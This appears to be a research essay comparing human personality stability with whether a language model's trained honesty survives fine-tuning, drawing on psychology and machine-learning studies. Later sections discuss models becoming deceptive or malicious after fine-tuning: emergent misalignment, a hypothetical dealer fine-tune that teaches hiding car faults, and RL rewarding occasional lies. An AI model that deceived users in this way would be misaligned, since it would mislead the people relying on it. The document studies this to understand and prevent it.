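In one study, people learned where coloured animals belonged on a grid. The colour determined one coordinate and the animal determined the other. Participants saw 9 of the 25 combinations and had to work out the rest. When combinations with the same colour or the same animal appeared one after another, 47 of 58 people succeeded, compared with 36 of 60 when the order was random. But other research has found that random order works better when there is no simple rule.

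A transformer that learned the grid only by changing its weights memorised the nine combinations and failed on the other 16. It also did worse when related examples were grouped together, because training on one group made it forget the previous one. The researchers then trained a transformer on 12,000 similar grids, so that it learned to use examples in its context. With its weights frozen, it was almost perfect on new grids and, like people, did better when related examples were grouped together. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 showed the same advantage from grouping without special training. When the researchers rotated the grid, so that changing the colour or the animal changed both coordinates, in-context learning mostly failed.

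The similarity in how the order of examples affects people and models is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had presented related examples together in all 12,000 of the transformer's training grids, and they confirmed that this caused its preference for that order. They don't know why the language models developed the same preference from ordinary text.

Their test of what a network retains after learning is more revealing. They let a transformer learn from its context while gradient descent updated its weights. When it could get the answer from the context, it made few errors, so its weights barely changed. When the researchers blocked its attention to some of the examples, it learned more slowly but retained more once the context was gone. Similarly, people who learn something while their working memory is busy need more practice but retain it better.

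This supports the comparison with working memory but also shows one way it is incomplete. A person's working memory operates alongside a long-term memory that keeps changing, whereas a released model's weights stay fixed. Russin and colleagues note that transformers also have no built-in capacity limit like that of human working memory, although some develop an effective one when they train on human memory tasks.

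### How much a model stores for each token

Patel tried to put a number on the difference between the weights and the context. Llama 3, a model from Meta, has a version with 70 billion weights that trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits for each weight, that works out as

$$\frac{70\times10^{9}\times16\ \text{bits}}{15\times10^{12}\ \text{tokens}}\approx 0.07\ \text{bits per token}$$

By contrast, the key-value cache grows by about 320 kilobytes for each token in the context, because each of the model's 80 layers stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each consisting of 128 numbers at 2 bytes per number. Patel calculated that the model takes in 35 million times as much information per token from its context as from pretraining, and wondered whether this explains why in-context learning seems more intelligent.

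But the ratio compares storage space, not information. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so specifying one takes at most 17 bits. The model computes the other roughly 2.6 million bits in a token's cache entry from the token, the earlier text and the weights, so it could rebuild a deleted cache from the text. If we count only new information, the context's advantage is at most a little over 200 to 1.

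The figure for pretraining is also only an average. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, objects that most training tokens contain little information or nothing new. The model can therefore devote more of its capacity to the rest. At Patel's average, a sentence that appears 1,000 times in the training text also gets about 70 bits per token, more than enough to store it word for word.

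The ratio does show a difference in access. The cache has a separate entry for every token, and attention can pick out any of them, while the weights blend trillions of tokens together. This supports Karpathy's comparison. But the context is not necessarily small beside the weights. Llama 3's weights take up 140 gigabytes, and at 320 kilobytes per token, a context of about 430,000 tokens would need just as much space.

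### What a model can do with what it has learned

If facts in the context are easier to access, a model should be able to use them more flexibly. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash by either fine-tuning it on made-up facts or putting the same facts in its context.

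One set of facts described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. The model had to name the celebrity from the description. With the facts in its context, it was nearly always right. After fine-tuning on sentences that gave the name first, it was almost always wrong, because it tended to answer with names that had come after descriptions in training.

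The gap was smaller in other tests. Fine-tuning did better on reversed facts when they belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge, perhaps because the model could also work out the answer from related facts. Context helped very little when the model knew only which larger group a category belonged to and had to infer the category's other properties. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model and used many nonsense words, which may have affected the results.

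To combine the strengths of both methods, they had a model draw inferences from the facts in its context, added these inferences to the training data, and fine-tuned on the result. This worked much better than ordinary fine-tuning and in many cases better than in-context learning. Karpathy thinks models need an equivalent of sleep, and this is a simple version of it.

In-context learning doesn't always generalise better than fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 open models on artificial languages made of strings of symbols, giving the models up to 1,024 examples. A model passed if it gave correct strings a higher probability than incorrect ones, including those with only small errors. Fine-tuning usually did better on new strings from the same language. The two methods did equally well on other languages, and succeeded only when these were similar to the one the model had learned.

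These results may conflict less than they seem to. Lampinen and colleagues mostly asked the model to recombine clearly stated facts, while Ghosh and colleagues asked it to learn a complicated pattern from many examples. Russin and colleagues similarly found that in-context learning worked on the simple grid but not on the rotated one.

Someone who learns which director made a film can usually recall the director from the title or the title from the director, and may still be able to next month. Human learning over a lifetime therefore combines flexibility with lasting memory. In these experiments, much of the flexibility comes from the context and the lasting memory comes from the weights, so in-context learning seems to resemble only part of how people learn.

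### Pretraining as in-context learning

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Nested Learning* that pretraining is itself a form of in-context learning, in which the context is the entire training set and the network compresses it into its weights. On this view, the main difference between the two is how often each part of the system changes. Attention responds to every new token, while the weights stop changing once training ends.

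Hope is a model based on the idea that brains work at many speeds rather than two. Its parts update at different rates. The fast parts adapt quickly but soon lose what they learned, while the slow parts keep it for longer. Its developers report promising results on tasks such as learning a new language and answering questions about new documents.

They compare ordinary language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new long-term ones. This comparison is more precise than the one with short-term memory because it explains why nothing in the context has a lasting effect. They date the condition to the end of pretraining, although developers can still add knowledge by fine-tuning.

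Like Amodei's hierarchy, *Nested Learning* places the kinds of learning on a range of timescales. This makes it less important to find the exact human counterpart of each stage. But if pretraining and reading a prompt are both in-context learning, we can no longer tell from the name whether a change will last. That depends on which part of the system stores the change and how quickly that part gets overwritten.

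### Long contexts and saved notes

Contexts have become too long to resemble a person's short-term memory. A person who hears 20,000 words a day would fill GPT-3's 2,000-token context in less than two hours, and DeepSeek-V4's million-token context in more than five weeks. But by age 20, that person would have heard enough to fill about 195 contexts of DeepSeek-V4's length. Mowshowitz repeats Amodei's point that in theory everything could go in the context, but models may not use it all well. Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of their largest datasets in the context, partly because they found interference as contexts got longer.

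A system that saves notes for later contexts resembles a person with amnesia who keeps a diary. Notes work best for things that are easy to write down. Leibo and colleagues make a similar distinction between explicit norms, such as laws, which people can recall and reason about, and implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, which people absorb through experience. A model could easily learn an explicit norm from notes, but it might need many examples or a change to its weights to learn an implicit one.

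Notes can also make the effects of in-context learning last. Suppose an assistant saves the note "this company's customers prefer not to hear about product defects". Saving it doesn't change the assistant's weights, so what it learned about honesty in training is intact. But the note will be part of every later conversation, and experiments are needed to find out whether it overrides that training. The note's influence would end as soon as someone deleted it, unlike a habit that a person has picked up over the years.

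## Do people keep their dispositions when taught, and why?

The argument from human stability relies on the assumption that people's habits and character survive teaching. Whether they do depends on where the disposition came from and what the person experienced later. A disposition may be inborn or learned in childhood, and training, a move to a new country, therapy or momentary pressure might dislodge it.

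### Instinct and training

The clearest evidence on inborn tendencies comes from animals. Keller and Marian Breland used food rewards to train animals for zoos, shop displays and television commercials. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they report training more than 6,000 animals from 38 species, including reindeer and whales. But some animals that had learned their acts well later stopped performing them properly.

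In one act, a pig carried large wooden coins to a piggy bank and received food after every four or five. It worked quickly at first, but over weeks or months it began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with its snout and toss them in the air. Eventually it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough food in a day. Making it hungrier didn't help, and the same thing happened with one pig after another. A raccoon learned to drop one coin into a box, but when it had to deposit two, it spent minutes rubbing them together. The rubbing got worse even though it earned no food.

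These animals had drifted into the ways their species get food. Pigs root in the ground, and raccoons rub and wash prey such as crayfish. Breland and Breland called this change in behaviour instinctive drift. They concluded that trained behaviour drifts towards a strong instinct close to it, even if this delays or prevents the reward.

Instinct doesn't always override training, though. Breland and Breland picked their examples from among their failures, and they rarely say how common each failure was. In one case where they do, about 20% of chickens that had to peck toy capsules off a slide began dragging them into the cage and pounding them on the floor, but most learned the task without trouble.

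The training may also have helped trigger the instinct. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) thought instinctive drift looked more like Pavlov's conditioning, in which an animal starts to respond to a signal that food is coming. On this reading, the coin had come to signal food, so the pig treated it like food.

Another of the Brelands' acts shows that a tendency can survive training without being visible. They taught chickens to pull a loop that swung a toy baseball bat, while a cage kept the chickens away from the ball. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, the chickens chased the ball all over the field and pecked at it, although they had never had access to it before.

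### Personality from childhood to old age

Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). Honesty isn't one of the five, so research on these traits is only indirect evidence about the honest accountant.

A trait can be stable in two senses. A person may stay at the same level or keep the same rank relative to other people. If everyone in a class becomes more conscientious by the same amount, their levels change but their rank order doesn't.

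Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, combined 3,217 correlations from 152 studies that had measured the same people twice. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their relative position, and 0 would mean that the first measurement said nothing about the second. The table gives their estimates for measurements 6.7 years apart. We can make a correlation r easier to interpret by calculating the chance that someone who was above average the first time is still above average the second time. For a normally distributed trait, this is

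$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

| Age | Correlation over 6.7 years | Chance of still being above average |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood | 0.31 | 60% |
| College years | 0.54 | 68% |
| 30 | 0.64 | 72% |
| 50 to 70 | 0.74 | 77% |

Chance would give 50%, so a child's personality is only a weak guide to what it will be seven years later. Measurement error makes all of these figures somewhat too low. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), which combined newer studies of 178,503 people, also found that stability rises through early life but increases little after age 25. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) notes that several studies suggested a decline in old age but others did not find one.

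Trait levels also change, and by more than most people expect. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime. People rated the five personality traits as more stable than nearly everything else on the list, including self-esteem and income. The researchers then analysed data from 166,971 people in four countries. Between the ages of 15 and 90, average extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations and neuroticism by 0.40, while conscientiousness rose by 0.48. The rises and falls along the way add up to 1.91 standard deviations for conscientiousness, compared with 1.43 for self-esteem.

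The premise that people stay the same is therefore appealing partly because of a common mistake. It is also weakest for childhood, when personality is least settled, and childhood is the comparable period if pretraining is like growing up.

### The language that adoptees lost

International adoption is a sharper test of early learning because the child leaves the old environment completely. *Brain imaging of language plasticity in adopted adults* (2003) reports on the Korean adoptees in France whom Constantinescu and colleagues mention. French families had adopted them as children, and as adults they spoke fluent French and had no conscious memory of Korean. The adoptees did no better on tests of Korean than French people who had never heard the language, and the two groups had similar brain activity while listening to Korean sentences.

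Later studies with more sensitive tests found that some trace of the first language does remain. In *Mapping the unconscious maintenance of a lost first language*, Pierce, Klein and colleagues (2014) studied children from China whom French-speaking families had adopted at about 13 months. Chinese, unlike French, uses tones (differences in pitch) to distinguish words. After an average of 12.6 years without Chinese, the adoptees processed these tones in the same part of the left hemisphere as children who spoke both languages. Children who had only ever spoken French used the right hemisphere.

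Norrman, Bylund and Thierry (2021), in *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees*, found a similar effect in young adults who had moved from China to Sweden as small children. The participants watched a silent comedy while a syllable repeated in their earphones, occasionally with a different tone or vowel. The researchers compared the brain's automatic response to the tone change, which matters in Chinese, with its response to the vowel change, which matters in Swedish. The response to the tone was larger by 0.64 standard deviations in adoptees and by 1.09 in native Chinese speakers. In native Swedes the difference was 0.22, too small to distinguish from chance. The adoptees' brain rhythms suggested that they still had the old distinction but were suppressing it.

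These traces can make relearning easier. Korean has three versions of the "t" sound, and the words for "daughter", "moon" and "mask" differ only in that sound. In *Early development of abstract language knowledge*, Choi, Cutler and Broersma (2017) trained 29 Korean adoptees and 29 other Dutch speakers to tell these sounds apart. The adoptees recognised no more Korean words than the others, scoring 46% against 48%, but they learned the sounds faster and improved more at pronouncing them. Those adopted before six months of age benefited as much as those adopted after 17 months. In *Phonetic learning is not enhanced by sequential exposure*, Korean adoptees had no such advantage with an unfamiliar Japanese sound distinction, so the benefit seems to come from memories of Korean rather than from a general talent for languages.

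The two sets of findings are compatible because the French study tested what adoptees could still do, while the later studies looked for faint traces or gave people a chance to relearn. The adoptees' advantage may be brief, since Choi and colleagues cite a study in which adoptees who had studied Korean for about two years were no better at perceiving its sounds than their classmates.

By this report's definition, the adoptees' Korean was fragile, because they no longer showed it after the move. But much of what they lost was easier to relearn than to learn from scratch. A lost disposition could leave a similar trace, although these studies concern speech sounds, not character.

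### Therapy, military service and ethics classes

Adult instruction is the closest match for the accountant's sales course. The strongest evidence that it can change character comes from psychotherapy. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017) combined 207 studies, mostly of therapy, and reports an average change of 0.37 standard deviations over about 24 weeks, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. Emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, changed most. The 0.37 average is close to the average fall in neuroticism between the ages of 15 and 90. But people often start therapy when they are feeling unusually bad, so some of them would have improved anyway.

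Brent Roberts, one of the researchers behind the review, gives three reasons to doubt that therapy only lifts people's mood without changing their personality. Treated people changed more than those in control groups, similar changes occurred in people who had not been in distress, and the effects lasted well over a year without fading. Most of the change came in the first month, faster than any theory of personality had predicted. He also warns that the studies were small, averaging 91 participants.

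People can also change a trait deliberately without therapy. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention* describes a randomised trial in which 1,523 adults chose a trait to change and the treated group used a coaching app for three months. This group reported larger changes in their chosen trait. But these are self-reports, and people who want to become more outgoing may describe themselves as more outgoing than they are. *Volitional Personality Development* calls for trials that also use other people's reports and observed behaviour, and that compare the programme with an alternative treatment.

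In these studies, the teaching was meant to change the trait. A sales course isn't meant to change anyone's honesty, so military service may be a better comparison. It completely changes a young person's daily life, but its main purpose is to train soldiers. Until 2011, German men had to do either military or civilian service. *Military training and personality trait development*, by Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues, followed a large group of them from their final years at school. Agreeableness rose by 0.21 standard deviations in those who had been in the military and by 0.32 in the others, according to The Psychologist. The gap was still there five years later. Other traits changed by similar amounts in both groups, which suggests that the recruits were mostly growing up.

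*Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2015) did not confirm the effect on agreeableness in a more representative sample. But the study had only 129 men. With groups of that size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of nearly 0.2 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed an effect of 0.1. Neither study gives much reason to think that military service transforms a recruit's character.

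Research on other life events also suggests that people mostly keep their dispositions. Bleidorn, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Life events and personality change*, combined 44 studies of 121,187 people and found reliable but small effects, with graduation and a first job among the largest. PsyPost's *Personality stays mostly the same after moving up in social class* reports similar stability in people who became better educated than their parents, although the researchers could not separate very elite universities from the rest.

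Ethics teaching lies between therapy and a sales course, because it targets a moral opinion but teachers don't usually try to remake the student. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 university students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the first group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the second. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among the larger purchases, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the other. So one course topic can affect what people do as well as what they say, but most purchases that would have included meat still did.

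### The pressure of the moment

Teaching can change a person's behavior for years, while a situation may change it for only a few minutes. For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hartshorne and May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie or steal in different settings. A child who cheated in one setting often didn't in another, and the average correlation between different tests was only about 0.23.

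This doesn't mean that the children had no tendency towards honesty. If r is the average correlation between single tests, the correlation between the averages of two sets of n similar tests is

$$R=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With nine tests in each set, this gives (9 × 0.23) / (1 + 8 × 0.23) ≈ 0.73. A child's honesty over many occasions therefore predicts their honesty over many others fairly well, even though their honesty on one occasion only weakly predicts their honesty on the next.

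Strong pressure can lead most people to do things they would normally refuse. In Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), an experimenter told 40 men to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake. Twenty-six of the men continued to the highest level, marked 450 volts. *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) repeated a version of the experiment but stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point 70% of participants were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent version.

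Situations and traits both affect behaviour, and neither determines it alone, though such experiments are sometimes taken as proof that situations matter far more than character. Funder and Ozer (1983), in *Behavior as a Function of the Situation*, converted the results of several famous experiments, including Milgram's, into correlations. The correlations were around 0.4, about the same as the upper limit that critics had set for the effect of personality on behaviour.

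Adults are most likely to keep their dispositions when their character is already settled and the teaching is about something else. Dispositions are much less likely to last in children, in anyone who loses their old environment completely, and in adults whose teachers deliberately try to change them. Instincts can outlast even intensive training, but mainly when the training involves something close to the instinct. Under pressure, people may also briefly act against a disposition that lasts for decades.

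This pattern is harder to explain. Bleidorn et al. (2021) warn that we still know little about when, why and how personality changes. Researchers have proposed several causes of stability, and each gives a different reason to expect or doubt stability in a fine-tuned model.

### Fast memory, slow memory and replay

In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) argue that the brain needs both a fast memory system, the hippocampus, and a slow one, the neocortex, because no single network can both learn quickly and keep what it already knows.

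Their example is a network that knows about birds and fish and then has to learn about penguins, which are birds but can't fly. We can reproduce the problem with only two weights. Suppose a network predicts whether an animal can fly, where 1 means yes and 0 means no:

$$\text{prediction}=w_{\text{bird}}\,x_{\text{bird}}+w_{\text{penguin}}\,x_{\text{penguin}}$$

Each x is 1 if the label applies and 0 if it doesn't. A sparrow has only the "bird" label, while a penguin has both "bird" and "penguin". After learning about ordinary birds, the network has a bird weight of 1 and a penguin weight of 0, so it predicts that penguins can fly.

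Now we train it on penguins alone. The error is 1, and both weights contributed to the prediction, so gradient descent lowers both equally. With a learning rate of 0.25, the first step takes them to 0.75 and −0.25, the next to 0.625 and −0.375, and so on until they reach 0.5 and −0.5.

| Training | Bird weight | Penguin weight | Prediction for a sparrow | Prediction for a penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
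| Ordinary birds | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Then penguins alone | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Then penguins mixed with ordinary birds | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The network has learned about penguins but no longer predicts with confidence that sparrows can fly. This is a very small example of catastrophic forgetting. It happened because the new training data contained no sparrows, so nothing in the loss counteracted the change to the bird weight. The network has room for both facts, since the weights in the last row are right about both animals.

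Forgetting also depends on how much the new lesson overlaps with what was learned before. If the new lesson had been about salmon, the "bird" label would not have applied, so the bird weight would have stayed the same. Real networks store many things in the same weights, so it is hard to predict what a new lesson will disturb.

McClelland and colleagues propose that the brain avoids this problem through replay. The hippocampus stores the encounter with the penguin separately and reactivates it later, especially during sleep. This trains the neocortex on the encounter repeatedly, mixed with other experiences, including those of ordinary birds, as in the last row of the table. Two findings support this theory. People with damage to the hippocampus struggle to form new memories of events but often keep their older ones. In rats, hippocampal cells that fire together while the animal explores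 tend to fire together again while it sleeps.

Standard fine-tuning has no equivalent of this. Developers train the model on new data, and the old text comes back only if they deliberately mix some in. Mixing it in resembles replay, and Constantinescu and colleagues' models kept their first language when training on it continued alongside the second. How much a large language model forgets without replay has to be measured experimentally, because it has far more weights than the models in these examples and its new data may overlap with the old in ways that reduce forgetting.

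The theory is also mainly about facts and events. People with a damaged hippocampus can still learn some new skills through practice, so the brain must acquire certain habits in another way. If honesty is more like a habit than a fact, replay may only partly explain why it lasts.

### Falling plasticity

People may also keep their dispositions because their brains become harder to change. Personality does become more stable up to about age 25, as this would predict. In *More Thoughts On Critical Windows*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares this to AI training, in which the learning rate usually starts high and then falls. He describes a cousin who bit into a cherry tomato as a small child, was upset when it burst, and still hates tomatoes in his thirties. Alexander suggests that children make larger updates than adults do, so one event can leave them with a belief that their smaller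 adult updates can't undo. As he points out, this doesn't explain why the tomato had a lasting effect when far more frightening events often don't.

Falling plasticity probably explains more about hearing and sight than about character. Roberts found that the personalities of adults in therapy changed substantially within a month. Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, found that an intervention had similar effects on older and younger adults. If brains simply became more rigid with age, the older group should have changed less. Pallier (2017) suggests that even the difficulty people have with second languages arises because they are still using their first, not because the brain has permanently lost its plasticity.

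Fine-tuning has only partial counterparts to what keeps people's dispositions stable. Developers usually raise the learning rate again when they begin fine-tuning, though often not to its earlier level. Even if they freeze the original weights, the weights they add can still change the model's behaviour. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving the model away from a reference copy, but this gives limited protection because developers usually calculate it on answers to the new training prompts. If those prompts are all about programming, the penalty does little to protect how the model comforts a grieving user. The penalty that Constantinescu and colleagues added to protect a first language imitates falling plasticity more closely, but it isn't a standard part of fine-tuning.

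### Choosing and interpreting experience

People also have some control over what they learn from. Jackson and colleagues found that young men who entered the military had already been 0.29 standard deviations less agreeable at school than those who chose civilian service. Schult and Sparfeldt found a gap of 0.33, though they could not confirm the later effect. If disagreeable people tend to choose environments where being agreeable matters less, their choices help keep them that way. An honest accountant may likewise turn down a job at a firm that expects her to mislead customers.

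A model has no such choice when developers fine-tune it on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning gives the model's existing dispositions more influence because it learns from its own attempts. Suppose a model lies once in every 1,000 answers and training uses groups of 16 answers, as in *DeepSeek-R1*. The chance that a group contains at least one lie is

$$1-0.999^{16}\approx 1.6\%$$

The other 98.4% of groups contain no lie, so training can't reward one. But this offers little protection over a long training run. If one lie earns a reward of 1 while the 15 honest answers in its group earn 0, the lie's advantage is about 3.9, so training makes it considerably more likely. As lies become more common, more groups will contain one.

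People also interpret what they are taught. The accountant can learn how a manipulative sales pitch works and decide never to use one. When a model trains on a demonstration of the same pitch, gradient descent makes the words of the pitch more probable, whether or not they fit the model's values. The model's existing state still affects what it learns. On Marks and colleagues' account, an example's effect depends on the behavior the network already predicts for each character. This is a kind of interpretation, but it doesn't let the assistant reject a lesson it disapproves of.

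### Living in the same world during the lesson

The accountant keeps most of her old life while she takes the course. She goes home to the same family and works with colleagues who expect her to be honest. If the course takes 20 of her 112 waking hours in a week, it fills about 18% of them. During the rest, she has many chances to practise her existing habits, and other people may object if she starts to behave differently. Jackson and Wright (2024), in *The process and mechanisms of personality change*, likewise discuss forces that promote stability and work against efforts to change.

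This may help explain why single life events have such small effects. Someone who starts a first job often keeps the same friends and family. The adoptees, by contrast, lost their country, their first family and everyone who spoke their language, and soon they could no longer speak it. Their age probably mattered too, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the change of environment.

In standard fine-tuning, the model trains only on the new examples. If they are all about selling, it gets no practice at admitting a mistake or delivering bad news. A developer can supply some of the missing experience by adding ordinary conversations to the training data, which is also a form of replay.

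Each time the accountant tells a customer an unwelcome truth, she may strengthen the habit. A released model's weights stay fixed between rounds of training, so it can give a million honest answers without becoming any more honest.

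## What does human stability predict about a fine-tuned model under each comparison?

Suppose adults usually keep their dispositions when they learn something unrelated. To get a prediction about a model from this, we have to decide what in the model corresponds to the disposition and what corresponds to the teaching. Honesty that a developer has trained into a model could correspond to either. If it corresponds to the disposition, we should expect it to last. If it corresponds to the teaching, the comparison is about whether the model keeps the dispositions it had before the developer trained it.

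*The alignment stability problem*, an essay on whether AI systems will keep their goals over time, compares a system's trained values to a person's dispositions. It tentatively suggests that people's most important values outlast most changes in what they want and believe. For example, most people who lose their religion still want to help others, and only change their minds about how. The essay is about future systems that keep learning after release, and this later learning corresponds to what a person is taught. But the same example could describe post-training a base model. The wish to help others would then correspond to the base model's tendencies, and the new beliefs to the developer's values.

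### Four ways to fill the slots

The table gives each mapping a short name and shows what it implies for honesty that comes from post-training.

| Mapping | Disposition | Teaching | Prediction for trained honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Upbringing:** post-training is upbringing, later fine-tuning is adult instruction | Trained honesty | Later fine-tuning | Robust to later fine-tuning |
| **Instruction:** pretraining is evolution or childhood, post-training is adult instruction | The base model's tendencies | Post-training | Fragile, because the base model's tendencies last |
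| **Evolution:** all weight training is evolution, context is a lifetime of learning | Trained honesty | Text in the context | Robust to prompts, with no prediction about more training |
| **Character:** fine-tuning chooses a character | The chosen character's traits | New evidence about the character | Depends on the new examples |

The instruction mapping's prediction depends on an extra assumption. The accountant kept her honesty after the sales course, but she also kept the sales technique. Human stability implies that the older disposition survives, not that the newer lesson disappears. On this mapping, trained honesty is fragile only if it conflicts with the base model's tendencies and they override it, as rooting overrode the trained behaviour in the Brelands' pigs. There is probably some conflict, since a base model is not consistently honest. Where a trained behaviour fits the base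 model's tendencies, the mapping gives no reason to expect it to fade.

Buckman's evolution mapping also predicts less than it seems to, because a prompt can't change the weights, so a model's trained honesty will be intact when the next conversation starts under any mapping. It does predict that if trained honesty is like a strong inborn tendency, a user should find it hard to talk the model out of it during a conversation. Further fine-tuning would correspond to more evolution, not to anything that happens in one person's life, so the accountant example is no evidence about its effects.

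### A car dealer's examples

Suppose a developer trains a model to be honest, and a used-car dealer then fine-tunes it on 2,000 replies to customers, each of which hides a fault in a car. The model will almost certainly learn to hide faults in cars, because the training makes such replies more probable. It is harder to predict whether it will stay honest about other things, such as the side effects of a drug or a mistake in its own work.

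On the upbringing mapping, the model is like someone who grew up honest and takes a job with a crooked car dealer. She may learn to mislead customers but stay truthful with her friends, so we would expect the model to lie about cars and little else. The evidence about people supports this prediction less firmly than it does for an ordinary sales course, because people change more when the teaching targets the trait itself, as therapy does, and the dealer's replies teach dishonesty.

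On the instruction mapping, the model learned honesty in one course, and the dealer's replies are a second course that contradicts it. Neither course is part of the model's deeper character, so the first has no special protection from the second. We would expect the model to become less honest on other subjects too, and to drift back towards the base model. Its honesty would then depend on the kind of text it was continuing, which is different from becoming a liar. A base model continues a medical textbook with mostly true statements and a swindler's letter with false ones.

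The evolution mapping gives no prediction for this case, because the dealer changed the weights. If the dealer had instead put 20 of the replies in the prompt, they would count as experience within a lifetime, and we would expect the model to remain somewhat reluctant to lie.

On the character mapping, we have to ask who would have written the dealer's replies. Suppose the model starts with a 99% probability of simulating an honest salesman and a 1% probability of simulating a crook. If a customer asks about faults, the honest salesman hides one 1% of the time and the crook 50% of the time. These numbers are invented. Each of the dealer's replies then multiplies the odds of the crook by 50:

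$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times 50\approx 0.51 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.01}{0.99}\times 50^2\approx 25$$

The probability of the crook is 34% after one reply and 96% after two. Since a crook probably lies about other things too, we expect dishonesty to spread well beyond cars.

However, a small change to the prompts could prevent this. Suppose each prompt asks for a misleading advert to use in a class on spotting fraud. An honest salesman and a crook might both write it 90% of the time, so the odds between the two stay the same however many examples the model trains on. Marks and colleagues call this technique inoculation prompting. They compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully, as praise for real bullying would.

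If the prompts don't show that the salesman knew about the fault, the author might also be careless rather than malicious, as with the insecure code. The model might then become less reliable on other subjects without becoming deceptive.

### Uncertainty about the mapping

If we don't know which mapping is right, we can weight each one's prediction by how much we believe it. Let c be our credence in a mapping, meaning the probability that it is the right one to use, and let p be the chance it gives that trained honesty survives the dealer's fine-tuning. The overall chance is

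$$P(\text{robust})=\sum_i c_i\,p_i$$

The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works. The upbringing mapping has a p of 0.8, and the instruction mapping has a p of 0.2. The evolution and character mappings share a row with a p of 0.5, because we can't make a prediction from either until we know more about the dealer's data.

| Mapping | Chance of robustness | Credence, evenly split | Credence, favouring upbringing |
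|---|---|---|---|
| Upbringing | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Instruction | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Evolution or character | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Overall chance of robustness** | | **0.50** | **0.62** |

If we split our credence evenly between the upbringing and instruction mappings, the fact about people gives no information about the model. Each mapping alone gives a fairly confident answer, but the two predictions cancel. Giving the upbringing mapping three times the credence of the instruction mapping raises the chance only to 0.62. Raising it to 0.70 would take 11 times the credence, with the last row still at 0.2.

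Even modest experimental evidence would matter more than disagreement about the mapping. Suppose two people who disagree about the mapping put the probability that trained honesty is robust at 0.50 and 0.62. After a result that is five times as likely if trained honesty is robust as if it is fragile, they would move to 0.83 and 0.89, leaving little difference between them.

### Choosing a mapping after the result

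One objection to the whole approach is that it predicts nothing if people choose the mapping after they know what happened. They can say that post-training was the model's upbringing if the dealer's model stays honest about drugs, or that it was only a course if the model starts lying about them.

Something like this has happened with emergent misalignment, the name researchers use for cases like the models that turned malicious after training on insecure code. In an interview with Qureshi, Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, said his leading explanation is that fine-tuning sometimes changes the model's idea of the character it is playing, which fits the character mapping. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* instead proposes that the model loses its inhibitions and behaves more like the original text predictor, which fits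 the instruction mapping. *Emergent Misalignment*, a researcher's blog post, takes a similar view and compares the misbehaviour to an impulse a person already had rather than a newly installed bad personality. A supporter of the upbringing mapping could add that well-raised people sometimes behave badly under bad influences.

We can test these explanations by looking at other habits from post-training, such as answering in French when told to. If the dealer's fine-tuning moves the model back towards the base model, it should weaken those habits too. If it makes the model simulate a crook, the model should still answer in French, since a dishonest assistant can follow that instruction. The test is imperfect because the dealer's examples are themselves answers to requests, so training on them may preserve the habit of following instructions. But someone could state both predictions before running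 it.

The forum discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* shows how easily a comparison can be made to fit a fact that seemed to contradict it. One commenter objected that developers usually lower the learning rate during training, while evolution has no such schedule. Another replied that more complex organisms generally have lower mutation rates, so someone clever could have predicted the falling learning rate from evolution. This is possible, but explaining a known fact is much weaker evidence than predicting it beforehand. The first commenter called the ability to fit facts afterwards "questionable evidence" of predictive power.

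Counting similarities doesn't avoid the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) points out that the count depends on how we divide things into properties, and that supporters of an analogy emphasise similarities while critics emphasise differences. Some similarities are also irrelevant. For example, "has the same colour as" relates swans in the same logical way that "has the same length as" relates lines. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of one length to do so.

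### Whether the model shares the cause

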